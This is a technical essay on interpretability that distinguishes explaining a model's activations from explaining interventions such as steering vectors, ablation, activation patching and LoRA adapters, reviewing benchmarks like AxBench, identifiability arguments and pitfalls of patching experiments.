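# Explaining an intervention versus explaining a model state

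## What it means to explain an intervention rather than a state

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. For large language models, most of this research concerns representation. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text and try to identify what they represent, such as that the sentence is in French or that its claim is false. Researchers and developers also change how models behave by adding a vector to the internal activity, deleting a component or retraining the weights on new examples. Deciding what would count as an explanation of such a change is a separate problem. Knowing what a pattern of activity represents in the unmodified model can help with this problem, but it can also mislead.

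Here, a *state* is the set of activations a model has while it processes an ordinary, unaltered input. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a model's activations or weights.

### The residual stream and the ways of changing it

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines its value h at a given token and layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. In Gemma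 2 2B, a small open Google model used in many of these experiments, h has 2,304 numbers. Every later block takes its input from the stream, which makes it a convenient place to intervene.

The simplest way to interfere is steering. The experimenter picks a layer and adds the same vector v to the stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The weights stay as they were, and setting α to zero undoes everything.

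Ablation takes something out. To remove a direction, the experimenter measures how far h extends along it and subtracts exactly that much. With v̂ for the direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

and the result has no component along v̂ at all. Ablation can also hit a whole attention head or neuron, whose output the experimenter sets to zero, to an average or to some other stand-in value.

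In activation patching, the experimenter stores h from a run on a source prompt, then overwrites h with that value during a run on a different prompt. If the output shifts toward what the source prompt would have given, the patched location in the network carried something relevant. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried this with output format in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. When a user requests JSON, Gemma 2 2B wraps it in markdown code fences every time. Copying activations from a clean-JSON run into the later layers of a fencing run removed the fences in all ten cases.

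Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Training on new examples turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, and ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, is the weight change. (People who add, scale or subtract weight changes call them task vectors.) A LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation, is a weight change of restricted shape:

ΔW = BA

Here A maps the input down to r numbers, and B maps those back up to full width. With r = 8, an adapter can change the matrix's output along only eight directions, and the input determines how far the output moves along each one.

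### One formula for all of them

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put several of these methods into a common form. Much of the computation inside a transformer layer consists of affine maps, Wh + b: a matrix times the input, plus a constant. An intervention turns this into

(W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

where m is again a strength. Subtract the original, and what remains is the intervention's contribution at that point, m(ΔWh + Δb). A steering vector has ΔW = 0 and changes only the constant term. A LoRA adapter has Δb = 0 and contributes BAh, which differs from one input to the next. Xu and colleagues cover steering, LoRA and fine-tuning of selected layers, but ablation and patching fit as well.

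| Intervention | What it adds at the site | Does the addition vary with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | αv | No |
| Removal of a direction | −(v̂·h)v̂ | In amount; the direction stays fixed |
| Activation patching | h(source) − h | Yes, and with the source prompt too |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | ΔWh + Δb | Yes |
| LoRA adapter | BAh | Yes, within r directions |

Removing a direction amounts to a rank-one weight change, so its effect on the activation depends on the input, whereas adding the same vector shifts the activation by the same amount for every input. Patching is the extreme case, since it removes everything the current input contributed at that location and substitutes a constant from another run.

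How much the input-dependent term matters in practice is something one has to measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split what a LoRA adapter adds into its average over inputs and the rest. If z is the activation that enters the matrix and μ its average,

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant first term accounted for 89% of the squared length of what rank-8 adapters added. The adapters could change each input differently, but they mostly add the same thing to all of them. Part of this uniformity comes from the activations, though, and would hold without any training. The changes that trained adapters make to the residual stream have a cosine of 0.91 with their average (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated), and adapters with random weights already reach 0.84.

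The formula describes one matrix at a time, but when every layer has an adapter, each adapter also changes the input to later ones. The formula also covers only what enters the network. A constant push can have different effects on different inputs because the layers above combine it with an h that varies, so an explanation must cover what those layers do with it.

### Two questions, one vector

Explaining a state means saying what h encodes on ordinary inputs. The usual test is a probe, a direction w whose score w·h should predict whether the text has some property. Explaining an intervention means saying why the changed model's output differs from the unchanged model's, for a stated set of inputs and a stated intervention strength.

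The question should specify the intervention's strength, m, because the answer depends on it. Xu and colleagues measured two quantities as they varied m. Preference is the log-odds of an answer that expresses the target concept against a matched answer that expresses its opposite. Utility is the log-odds of a coherent and relevant answer of either kind. For small m, preference rose linearly, but the curve then bent and flattened. Utility peaked near m = 0 and fell in both directions. "This vector makes the model more power-seeking" may therefore describe the effect well at low strength but poorly at high strength, where much of the effect is that the model stops making sense.

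Both questions can apply to a single vector. Run a model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, average h over each set, and subtract:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Used as a probe, this mean difference gives every text a score, Δμ·h. Steering adds a multiple of the same vector to h, giving h + αΔμ. Identifying the vector as a "truth direction" with the probe does not show that its relation to truth is what makes steering work.

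Sadeghi and Becker tested that inference in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Σ measures how widely h spreads within each set of texts, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far to ignore that spread. At large λ the direction is simply Δμ. At small λ it becomes a discriminant that corrects for the spread. They compared steering effects at a fixed side effect on unrelated sentences, so no direction could win by pushing harder. The best probes sat near the discriminant end, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a random text with the property outscores a random text without it; guessing gives 0.5.) At Δμ itself, detection fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering went the other way and worked best much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as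 Δμ did. Sentiment was a milder case, in which the best probe steered about as well as Δμ.

To see why this can happen, suppose h has two coordinates, where the first is the concept plus some noise and the second is a copy of that noise. The mean difference is then (1, 0). The best probe is close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. But if we add (1, −1) to h, half of the change (in squared length) is in the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept.

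The mean difference can fail too, and in one case it had the wrong sign. Galeone and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B questions about invented places and people ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") alongside matched real ones. The mean difference separated the two perfectly, but when they added it to the residual stream, the model refused less and fabricated more. That test used 100 questions, and the vector seems to reflect differences in how the prompts were built, so the result is probably better evidence about careless naming than about hallucination. The same researchers found that detection and control do coincide for code fences. A single direction, computed from the model's output vocabulary, both detected the fences and removed them on every query.

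*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the texts and token positions that supplied the activations used to build steering vectors. Answers that already displayed the target behaviour, such as a reply full of emoji, produced the worst vectors, with an average success rate of about 0.2. The last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before any answer existed, produced vectors with a success rate of 0.48. Activations that reflect what the model has just written seem to be poorly suited to making it write the same thing again.

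Tools built to explain states can also fail when applied to an intervention. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) ran an SAE on a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The top feature had an activation of 95.04. When they ran the SAE on a vector of zeros, the same feature ranked first at 89.06, and the list below it was much the same. The decomposition mostly reflected the SAE itself, because its built-in constants suit ordinary activations, which are far longer than a steering vector and contain components that are removed when the vector is computed by subtracting means. The SAE also couldn't assign negative amounts to features. About half of the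 features active on the prompts used to make the vector were more active on the negative prompts, so the vector presumably works in part by reducing some features.

Recent methods for interpreting steering vectors differ in whether they focus on a state or an intervention. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) treats a vector much like a state. Its method generates example texts for the direction, and a judge model picks the matching concept from ten candidates. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) starts from the change the vector causes. Its method steers the model with each vector, and a judge compares the steered responses with the unsteered ones. The first method can identify the correct concept without showing what the vector does at a given strength. The second does examine the vector's effects, but it finds only those that general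 instructions happen to bring out.

### AxBench: separate scores for detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison, scoring methods on both jobs with the same concepts. It used 500 concept descriptions for each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without.

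In the detection test, each method scores unseen passages, including hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, with the intervention applied at 14 strengths. Half of the instructions are used to choose the best strength for the other half. A judge model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

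| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
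| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |

The linear probe and the mean difference are practically tied on detection, yet the mean difference steers more than twice as well. In the two SAE rows, which use the same dictionary, choosing features by how well they detect the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The bag-of-words baseline only counts words and never uses the model's activations, yet it reaches 0.914 on detection, so a method can score high on these texts without having found anything the model uses.

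Later work has revised parts of the ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels limited the SAEs' performance. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, chose a strength for each feature, and got steering close to the LoRA score, though still below prompting. The supervised steering vector's very low score also looks unreliable. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, reran 23 methods with newly generated training data. At a layer where AxBench gave that vector 0.001 overall, the vector raised the concept score by 0.71 out of 2. The linear probe still did poorly. Their results table for that layer omits every method whose overall gain fell below 0.1, and it includes the mean difference but not the probe.

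*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. On ten AxBench concepts, the method that detected better than an SAE also steered better. This compares only two methods, so it weighs little against the larger tables. The same experiment could not test steering with a third method, an activation oracle, because it explains a state without yielding a direction to add.

The AxBench score covers only a narrow range of damage. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on the AxBench score, but none had a stronger effect than prompting without also having greater side effects overall.

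### Three standards for an explanation

An explanation of an intervention is useful to the extent that an experiment could contradict it. Researchers apply three different tests, often without distinguishing between them.

Explanations of interventions most commonly claim behavioural equivalence, meaning that two interventions produce the same outputs over a stated set of inputs and strengths. Saying that an adapter "just makes the model answer in French" implies that a simpler intervention, perhaps a single vector, would do the same. The explanation fails if the two interventions produce different outputs for any input or strength in the stated set. It also fails if it gets the direction of the effect wrong, as calling the mean difference for invented entities a "caution" vector would have done.

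Many different vectors can steer a model to the same behaviour, so matching outputs do not show how the effect comes about. An explanation by parts identifies the components that produce the effect and describes how they do so. The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the effect that remains when only the identified components can act. The explanation fails if the effect vanishes under that restriction, or if it survives when the experimenter disables those components.

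In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compare two interventions that have similar effects on a model's output but change h differently. They trained a model to keep track of a changing state and found a small subspace of h from which it computed the next step. Editing that subspace produced the predicted next step in 80% of cases. An ordinary steering vector did so in 64%, but only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace. Saying that the vector works by writing a new state into the subspace would fit the outputs fairly well, but it would be wrong about what the vector writes at that layer. The experiment does not rule out that later layers turn it into something similar.

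The third standard concerns side effects, which are changes in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause. An explanation fails this standard if it implies that only the intended behaviour changes when other behaviour changes too. Sadeghi and Becker measure side effects on neutral sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. A value of zero means that the intervention did not change the predictions on those sentences. They warn that two interventions with equal values on neutral text may still disrupt particular tasks to different degrees, so a low value is only weak evidence that a task such as arithmetic is unaffected.

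*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) lists eight criteria for comparing steering with fine-tuning and prompting. Reliability and generalisation concern the range of inputs over which an equivalence should hold, and specificity is the same as the side-effect standard. None of the eight concerns the parts of the model through which a method acts. That omission is reasonable for someone choosing a method, but it leaves out most of what an interpretability researcher wants to know.

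A stand-in that was behaviourally equivalent to the original intervention on every possible input would also reproduce its side effects. Real test sets are narrow and usually consist of prompts chosen to show the intended effect. A stand-in can therefore match the original on every test prompt but miss its side effects, such as changes in how the model refuses requests or does arithmetic.

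## Theory: why different interventions can produce the same behaviour

A steering vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, but a test of its effect may produce only one number, such as a politeness score for the answers. Many vectors will get the same score. Better tests would rule some of them out, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many would remain indistinguishable even if researchers could observe every output on every prompt.

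### The null-space argument

The argument concerns logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Let o(h) be the list of all logits when the residual stream at some layer has the value h. For a small push, the logits change roughly in proportion:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of h. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that coordinate.

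The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. If we add one of these to the steering vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the logits shift exactly as before, as far as the approximation goes. Any multiple of v₀ does the same, so there are infinitely many such vectors, and for large multiples the sum hardly resembles v.

Take a model with three coordinates and two outputs, and suppose that on a certain prompt

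J₁ = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1]]

The first output follows the first coordinate, and the second output follows the sum of the other two. The vector v = (2, 0, 0) shifts the outputs by (2, 0). So does v′ = (2, 5, −5), because the 5 and the −5 cancel. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.27, yet they change the outputs on this prompt in the same way.

On another prompt the Jacobian might be

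J₂ = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]]

Now v still gives (2, 0), but v′ gives (2, 5). The difference between the vectors, (0, 5, −5), is in the null space of J₁ but not in that of J₂. Only the zero vector is in both null spaces, so these two prompts are enough to determine v. The ambiguity remains across all prompts only if the same direction is in the null space for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise this but reply that more prompts would not help, because all prompts probe the same small set of output dimensions. In their illustration, they assume that every prompt measures the same 139 of Qwen2.5-3B's 2,048 dimensions. They did not compute null spaces for different prompts and compare them.

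They offer a second argument, based on changing coordinates. If we replace h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change, the altered model steered with Av behaves like the original steered with v. This is true, but it changes the model along with the vector, so it doesn't produce a second vector for the original model.

The choice of coordinates does affect how different two vectors appear. If we measure the second and third coordinates in the example in units ten times larger, v′ becomes (2, 0.5, −0.5) and J₁ becomes [[1, 0, 0], [0, 10, 10]]. The outputs stay the same, but the cosine between v and v′ rises from 0.27 to 0.94. (A real transformer does not allow this change freely, because its normalisation layers depend on the ordinary length of h.) The same change shrinks a steering vector's second and third coordinates tenfold, whereas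 a probe's matching coefficients must grow tenfold to keep its scores the same. For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats steering vectors and probes as different kinds of object, which researchers can compare by cosine only after choosing how to measure length and angle.

### Is there a null space common to all prompts?

The shape of J does not guarantee a nonzero null space. In Gemma 2 2B, J has 256,000 rows and only 2,304 columns, so it can have full rank. In that case the null space contains only the zero vector, and there is nothing to add to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that full rank is possible, and their formal assumptions require only a rank of at least one. They expect the real rank to be far lower and give figures of 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But they computed these figures from the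 spread of the activations, which shows where h usually lies, not how strongly the logits respond when someone pushes h elsewhere.

Work on the response itself gives very different numbers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B to measure how a change at the bottom of the network affects the top. The effective rank, which measures how evenly the response is spread over directions, is about 436 for the last layer alone and only 6.7 over the full depth. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, average JᵀJ over prompts. This is closer to what the argument needs, because a direction is null in the average only if it has no effect for essentially all prompts. They estimate an effective rank of about 1,990 for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Effective rank can't exceed true rank,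 so if their estimate is right, at most 314 of the 2,304 dimensions are null for every prompt.

Neither number is enough to settle the question. A matrix with seven strong directions and thousands of weak ones has a low effective rank but may have no null space. Sarkar and Deka counted how many SAE features noticeably influenced the output as the SAE grew, then extrapolated, rather than computing J directly. Their bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is far above the number of dimensions that exist. Both results could be roughly right if each prompt uses a few directions and different prompts use different ones. In that case a varied set of prompts would remove most of the ambiguity, as J₂ does in the example.

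In at least one case, different interventions produce exactly the same behaviour. Every block in GPT-2 subtracts the average of the residual stream vector's coordinates before using the vector, and so does the final step before the logits. Adding the same number to all coordinates therefore does not change the output, on any prompt and at any strength. This is only one dimension out of 768 in the smallest GPT-2, and Llama and Qwen models do not subtract the average.

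Weak directions are probably much more common than null ones. If the second row of J₁ were (0, 1, 0.99), v′ would shift the second output by 0.05, which is easy to miss, but at ten times the strength the shift would be 0.5. A model can also use directions that look null when one matrix is considered alone. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write almost exclusively to directions that the final output matrix maps nearly to zero. These neurons make h longer, so the normalisation just before that matrix scales down the other components of h, which changes the model's confidence.

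J also covers only the next token. Later positions can attend to the altered position, so a push that leaves one prediction unchanged may still affect the next one. Vectors that match approximately, on limited prompts and at moderate strengths, are easy to find, but no one has yet proven that infinitely many match exactly on all prompts for the models Venkatesh and Kurapath studied.

### What the steering experiments measured

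Venkatesh and Kurapath tested a consequence of their theory in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). For each trait, they computed a vector v as the mean difference between two contrasting sets of prompts. For formality, one set included a request for a professional email and the other a request for a text to a friend. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v and compared the trait scores of the resulting answers. The average Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other. Both are below 0.2, which by convention counts as a small effect.

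This fits the theory, but it would also happen without any null space. The random vectors were chosen to be perpendicular to v, not to lie in the null space of J. A small push along v changes a trait score in proportion to q·v, where q is the single direction the score responds to. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with q, so adding one barely changes the score, even when J has full rank.

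The same geometry allows perpendicular vectors to have the same steering effect. For example, a hundred mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with q. Each then changes the score as much as a vector along q that is one tenth as long.

The length of the random vector also matters. In the main test it was 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give the length of v. If v had a length of, say, 10, the sum would have a cosine of 0.995 with v, and similar steering would be unsurprising. In an appendix, they made the two lengths equal. The random addition then moved the logits 54 to 105% as far as v did, so it changed the outputs in ways that the trait score does not measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath reasonably compare v to a steady wind and the random addition to turbulence, but this means that v and the sum do not meet their own definition of equivalence, which requires identical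 outputs.

It is unclear whether v changed the traits at all. The paper has no table that compares steering with no steering. One plot of formality includes a strength of zero, but it is meant to show that the curves for the two vectors coincide. A version of the paper that tests formality, politeness and humour gives some reason to doubt that v had an effect. Its "Perp-Only" column, which seems to give the score under the random vector alone as a percentage of the score under v, ranges from 95.6 to 101.5%. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* presents similar figures, 95 to 100%, in its conference abstract as evidence that perpendicular vectors retain the steering effect. But there is no particular reason to expect a random vector to make text more formal, so if it does as well as v, the most likely explanation is that neither had much effect.

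Other results in that version fit poorly with equivalence. Scores under v and under the perturbed vector correlated only weakly, between −0.03 and 0.41, so they match mostly on average, though noise from sampling the answers may partly explain the weak correlation. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt, Cohen's d averaged 0.35 and reached 0.63 for politeness on safety-related prompts in Llama.

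Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted vectors for the same trait by two methods and found cosines between −0.54 and +0.32. At −0.54, the two vectors point partly in opposite directions. If both reliably increased the trait, this would be better evidence than the random additions that different interventions can produce the same behaviour, because neither vector would contain the other. Without an unsteered baseline, though, similar scores could again mean that both vectors had little effect.

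*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) includes the kind of control that is missing here. It studies a vector for what a user wants from a message, which affects whether the model offers feedback on the message or just acknowledges it. None of 48 random vectors of the same length matched the real vector's effect in either of two models. Their effects varied in sign and centred near zero, as one would expect if the real vector is special. But the largest random effect was close to the real one, at 13 compared with 14 in one model and 15 compared with 16 in the other, so a random direction can have nearly as large an effect as one with a meaningful origin.

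### One adapter, many factorisations

LoRA adapters have an ambiguity that needs no approximation. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

because G and its inverse cancel. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) therefore defines a LoRA update as the whole class of factor pairs with the same product. The members of this class are different ways of writing one weight change, whereas v and v′ above were two separate interventions. No input or strength can distinguish them.

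This causes trouble when someone tries to explain an adapter one component at a time, where a component is one column of B multiplied by the matching row of A. Suppose the weight change is [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. One way to write it is as the sum

[[2, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

With G = [[1, 10], [0, 1]], the same weight change becomes

[[2, −10], [0, 0]] + [[0, 10], [0, 1]]

After the second component is deleted, the first version's matrix only doubles the first input, while the second version's also subtracts ten times the second input. An ablation experiment on "component 2" would therefore give different results for the same adapter. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that, depending on the choice of G, such a deletion can alter the weight change by an arbitrarily large amount, but never by less than the adapter's smallest nonzero singular value.

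Kim also shows how much this can matter in practice, using attention heads. A head decides which tokens to attend to by multiplying a query matrix with a key matrix. Scaling one by c and the other by 1/c leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the gradients that some methods use to rank heads by importance. Kim rescaled a sentiment classifier in this way and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from both the original and the rescaled version. The two versions had made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings differed on four of the heads, and after pruning one version scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%. A researcher who uses such a score to pick out the important parts of a model may therefore be explaining an arbitrary choice in how its weights are written.

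An adapter's product BA and its singular values are the same for every factor pair that produces it. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the subspaces spanned by the two factors are the same too, so the directions an adapter reads from and writes to are well defined. The role of an individual component, such as the third, is well defined only if some rule fixes the factors. The singular value decomposition is one such rule when the singular values are all different. A training method can also supply one. In two adapters, the method in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) ranked components so that the first few captured more of the weight change than they did in random order.

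### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

In explanations by parts, researchers often claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They test this by applying activation patching to the part of h that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables. The test counts as a success if the output changes as it would in the algorithm. To locate the variable in h beforehand, researchers usually train an invertible map that converts h into new coordinates, a few of which stand for the variable. They usually require the map to be a rotation or something similarly simple.

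Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task will fit any network that solves that task. The theorem makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and, for each possible output, have some value of h that produces it. The network's neurons must be able to accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps, and the network must solve the task. An unrestricted map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs involved from h and selects a value of h that leads to the output the algorithm specifies.

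Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem, since they include networks that cannot do the task, which was to name the recipient when one of two people gives something away. With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights, so the solution must have come largely from the map. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

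This last result offers a possible defence of the method, which is to avoid the triviality by keeping the map linear. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitive but say they can't justify it formally, and some linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. A linear map could also miss some concepts, since there is evidence that not all of them are linearly encoded.

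Another defence is to test whether the map generalises. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The flexible map did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the names were absent from training, so an ordinary held-out test set is not enough. The theorem's assumptions can also be challenged. A language model has far fewer dimensions than tokens, which can make some outputs unreachable, although Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that this is rare.

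This problem is much smaller for a steering vector, which adds the same vector on every input. It grows with the flexibility of the intervention, and a trained map is very flexible because the change it makes to h depends on h.

### What an equivalence class shares

Non-uniqueness is a serious problem for questions about states. If two nearly perpendicular vectors both make a model more polite, the success of either one is poor evidence that the model represents politeness along that direction. Probes have the same weakness. Galeone and colleagues used a mean difference to separate real from invented entities, but a second direction, whose cosine with the first was only 0.11, separated them about as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that could single out one vector, such as that the true vector has few nonzero coordinates or keeps a consistent relation to vectors at other layers.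 They did not test whether these assumptions hold or whether using them recovers the right vector.

An intervention can be explained without identifying a unique vector. On the first prompt in the example, every vector equivalent to v has a first coordinate of 2 and second and third coordinates that add up to zero. Those two facts fully account for the change in the outputs. The second coordinate of v is also zero, but this is not part of the explanation, because v′ has a 5 there and changes the outputs in the same way. Adding the second prompt makes the class of equivalent vectors smaller, and the second coordinate then matters. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on the prompts it has to cover.

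Whether two interventions produce the same behaviour also depends on which outputs count. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared steering methods on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs", and adjusted the strength of each vector so that all had the same effect on the target form. They designed their own vectors to disturb other predictions as little as possible. In GPT-2 Small, these changed the probabilities of unrelated words less than the vectors from five established methods did, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5. All the vectors are equivalent if only the target form counts, and nothing they share would explain why some have larger side effects. Among vectors with the same effect on the target and equally small side effects, Wang and colleagues choose the shortest.

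*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a direction can affect a network's internal computation while barely changing its predictions, so interventions in the same class may act through different parts of the network. However, dissimilar vectors sometimes act through the same circuit, and some internal differences are harmless.

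## Patching and ablation experiments: when an intervention reveals the model's own mechanism

To find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour, researchers patch or ablate one part at a time and watch the output. They do this for behaviour the model learned in training and for behaviour that a steering vector or fine-tune has added. In both cases they measure the altered network to draw a conclusion about the network before the patch or ablation. That conclusion is sound only if the altered network still works in the same way.

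### Restoring and corrupting

Activation patching uses two prompts: a clean one, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. If an activation from the clean run brings the behaviour back in the corrupted run, it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. If an activation from the corrupted run breaks the behaviour in the clean run, the clean activation was necessary. (Researchers call these two experiments denoising and noising.)

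Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results about whether it matters. Suppose a behaviour depends on component C, which is active only if A and B both are. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but when both are corrupted, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. An experimenter who only restores single components will therefore miss A and B. Now suppose C needs only one of them. Restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works, so an experimenter who only corrupts single components will miss both.

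*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains another way automated searches can go wrong. When C needs both A and B, restoring A first changes nothing. If the search then treats A as irrelevant but leaves it restored, restoring B brings the behaviour back, and the search lists only B.

A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer without being the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value alone brings back the answer, but this doesn't make the head dispensable, because that value already contains the head's contribution.

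Patching can only detect components that treat the two prompts differently. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" may locate the parts that handle the person, but not the parts that make the answer a country, since both prompts need those. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a value taken from the clean run may not fit the corrupted context. It recommends relying on a pattern of results in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to held-out prompts.

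### What to put in place of a removed component

An ablation needs a stand-in value, and the result can depend heavily on which one the experimenter picks. Suppose a head outputs 4 on three quarters of prompts and 6 on the rest, and the model answers correctly only if the later layers receive a value within 0.4 of the right number.

| Stand-in value | What the ablation measures | Correct answers in the example |
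|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | | 100% |
| Zero | Loss of the whole output, including the part that never varies | 0% |
| Average (4.5) | Loss of all variation with the input | 0% |
| Value from a random prompt (resample ablation) | Replacement by a realistic output that may belong to the wrong input | 62.5% |
| Best constant (optimal ablation; here 4) | Loss of the head's information, with as little other damage as possible | 75% |

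The head therefore seems to account for between 25 and 100 percentage points of accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations it could really have, and this head never outputs the average, 4.5. Resampling avoids that problem, but later layers then receive activations from two different prompts. The result also depends on which prompt the experimenter chooses, and accuracy falls to 0% if the value always comes from a prompt where the head outputs the other number.

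*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes optimal ablation, in which the experimenter chooses the replacement values that minimise distortion. This suits someone who wants to know how much the network depends on the head's information about the input. Someone who plans to delete the head from a deployed model should use zero, because they need to know the effects of that intervention.

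### Self-repair

Later components can compensate for a missing one. GPT-2 Small has "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the text so that the model can predict it. When researchers ablate one, backup heads that normally do little take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups make up for about 70% of the loss.

If backup heads replace 70% of an ablated head's contribution, ablating a head that adds 10 to the logit of the right name will lower that logit by only 3. Both numbers are correct, but the 3 is measured in the altered network, where the backup heads are active. An explanation of the ablation therefore has to include the backup heads, while an explanation of how the unaltered model finds the name needs the 10. Path patching can measure the 10 because it lets a change reach only one chosen target. If that target is the output, the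 backup heads receive their usual input and do not compensate.

If the repair were complete, the ablation would have no visible effect, so a null result is weak evidence that a component is idle.

### Learning which part to patch

Patching a whole component replaces everything it encodes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) aims to replace only the part that holds one variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define it with an invertible matrix W that converts h into new coordinates. A diagonal matrix D has ones for the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable and zeros for the others. The patched activation is

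ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh + DWh(source)]

For a single direction v of length one, this becomes

ĥ = h + (v·h(source) − v·h)v

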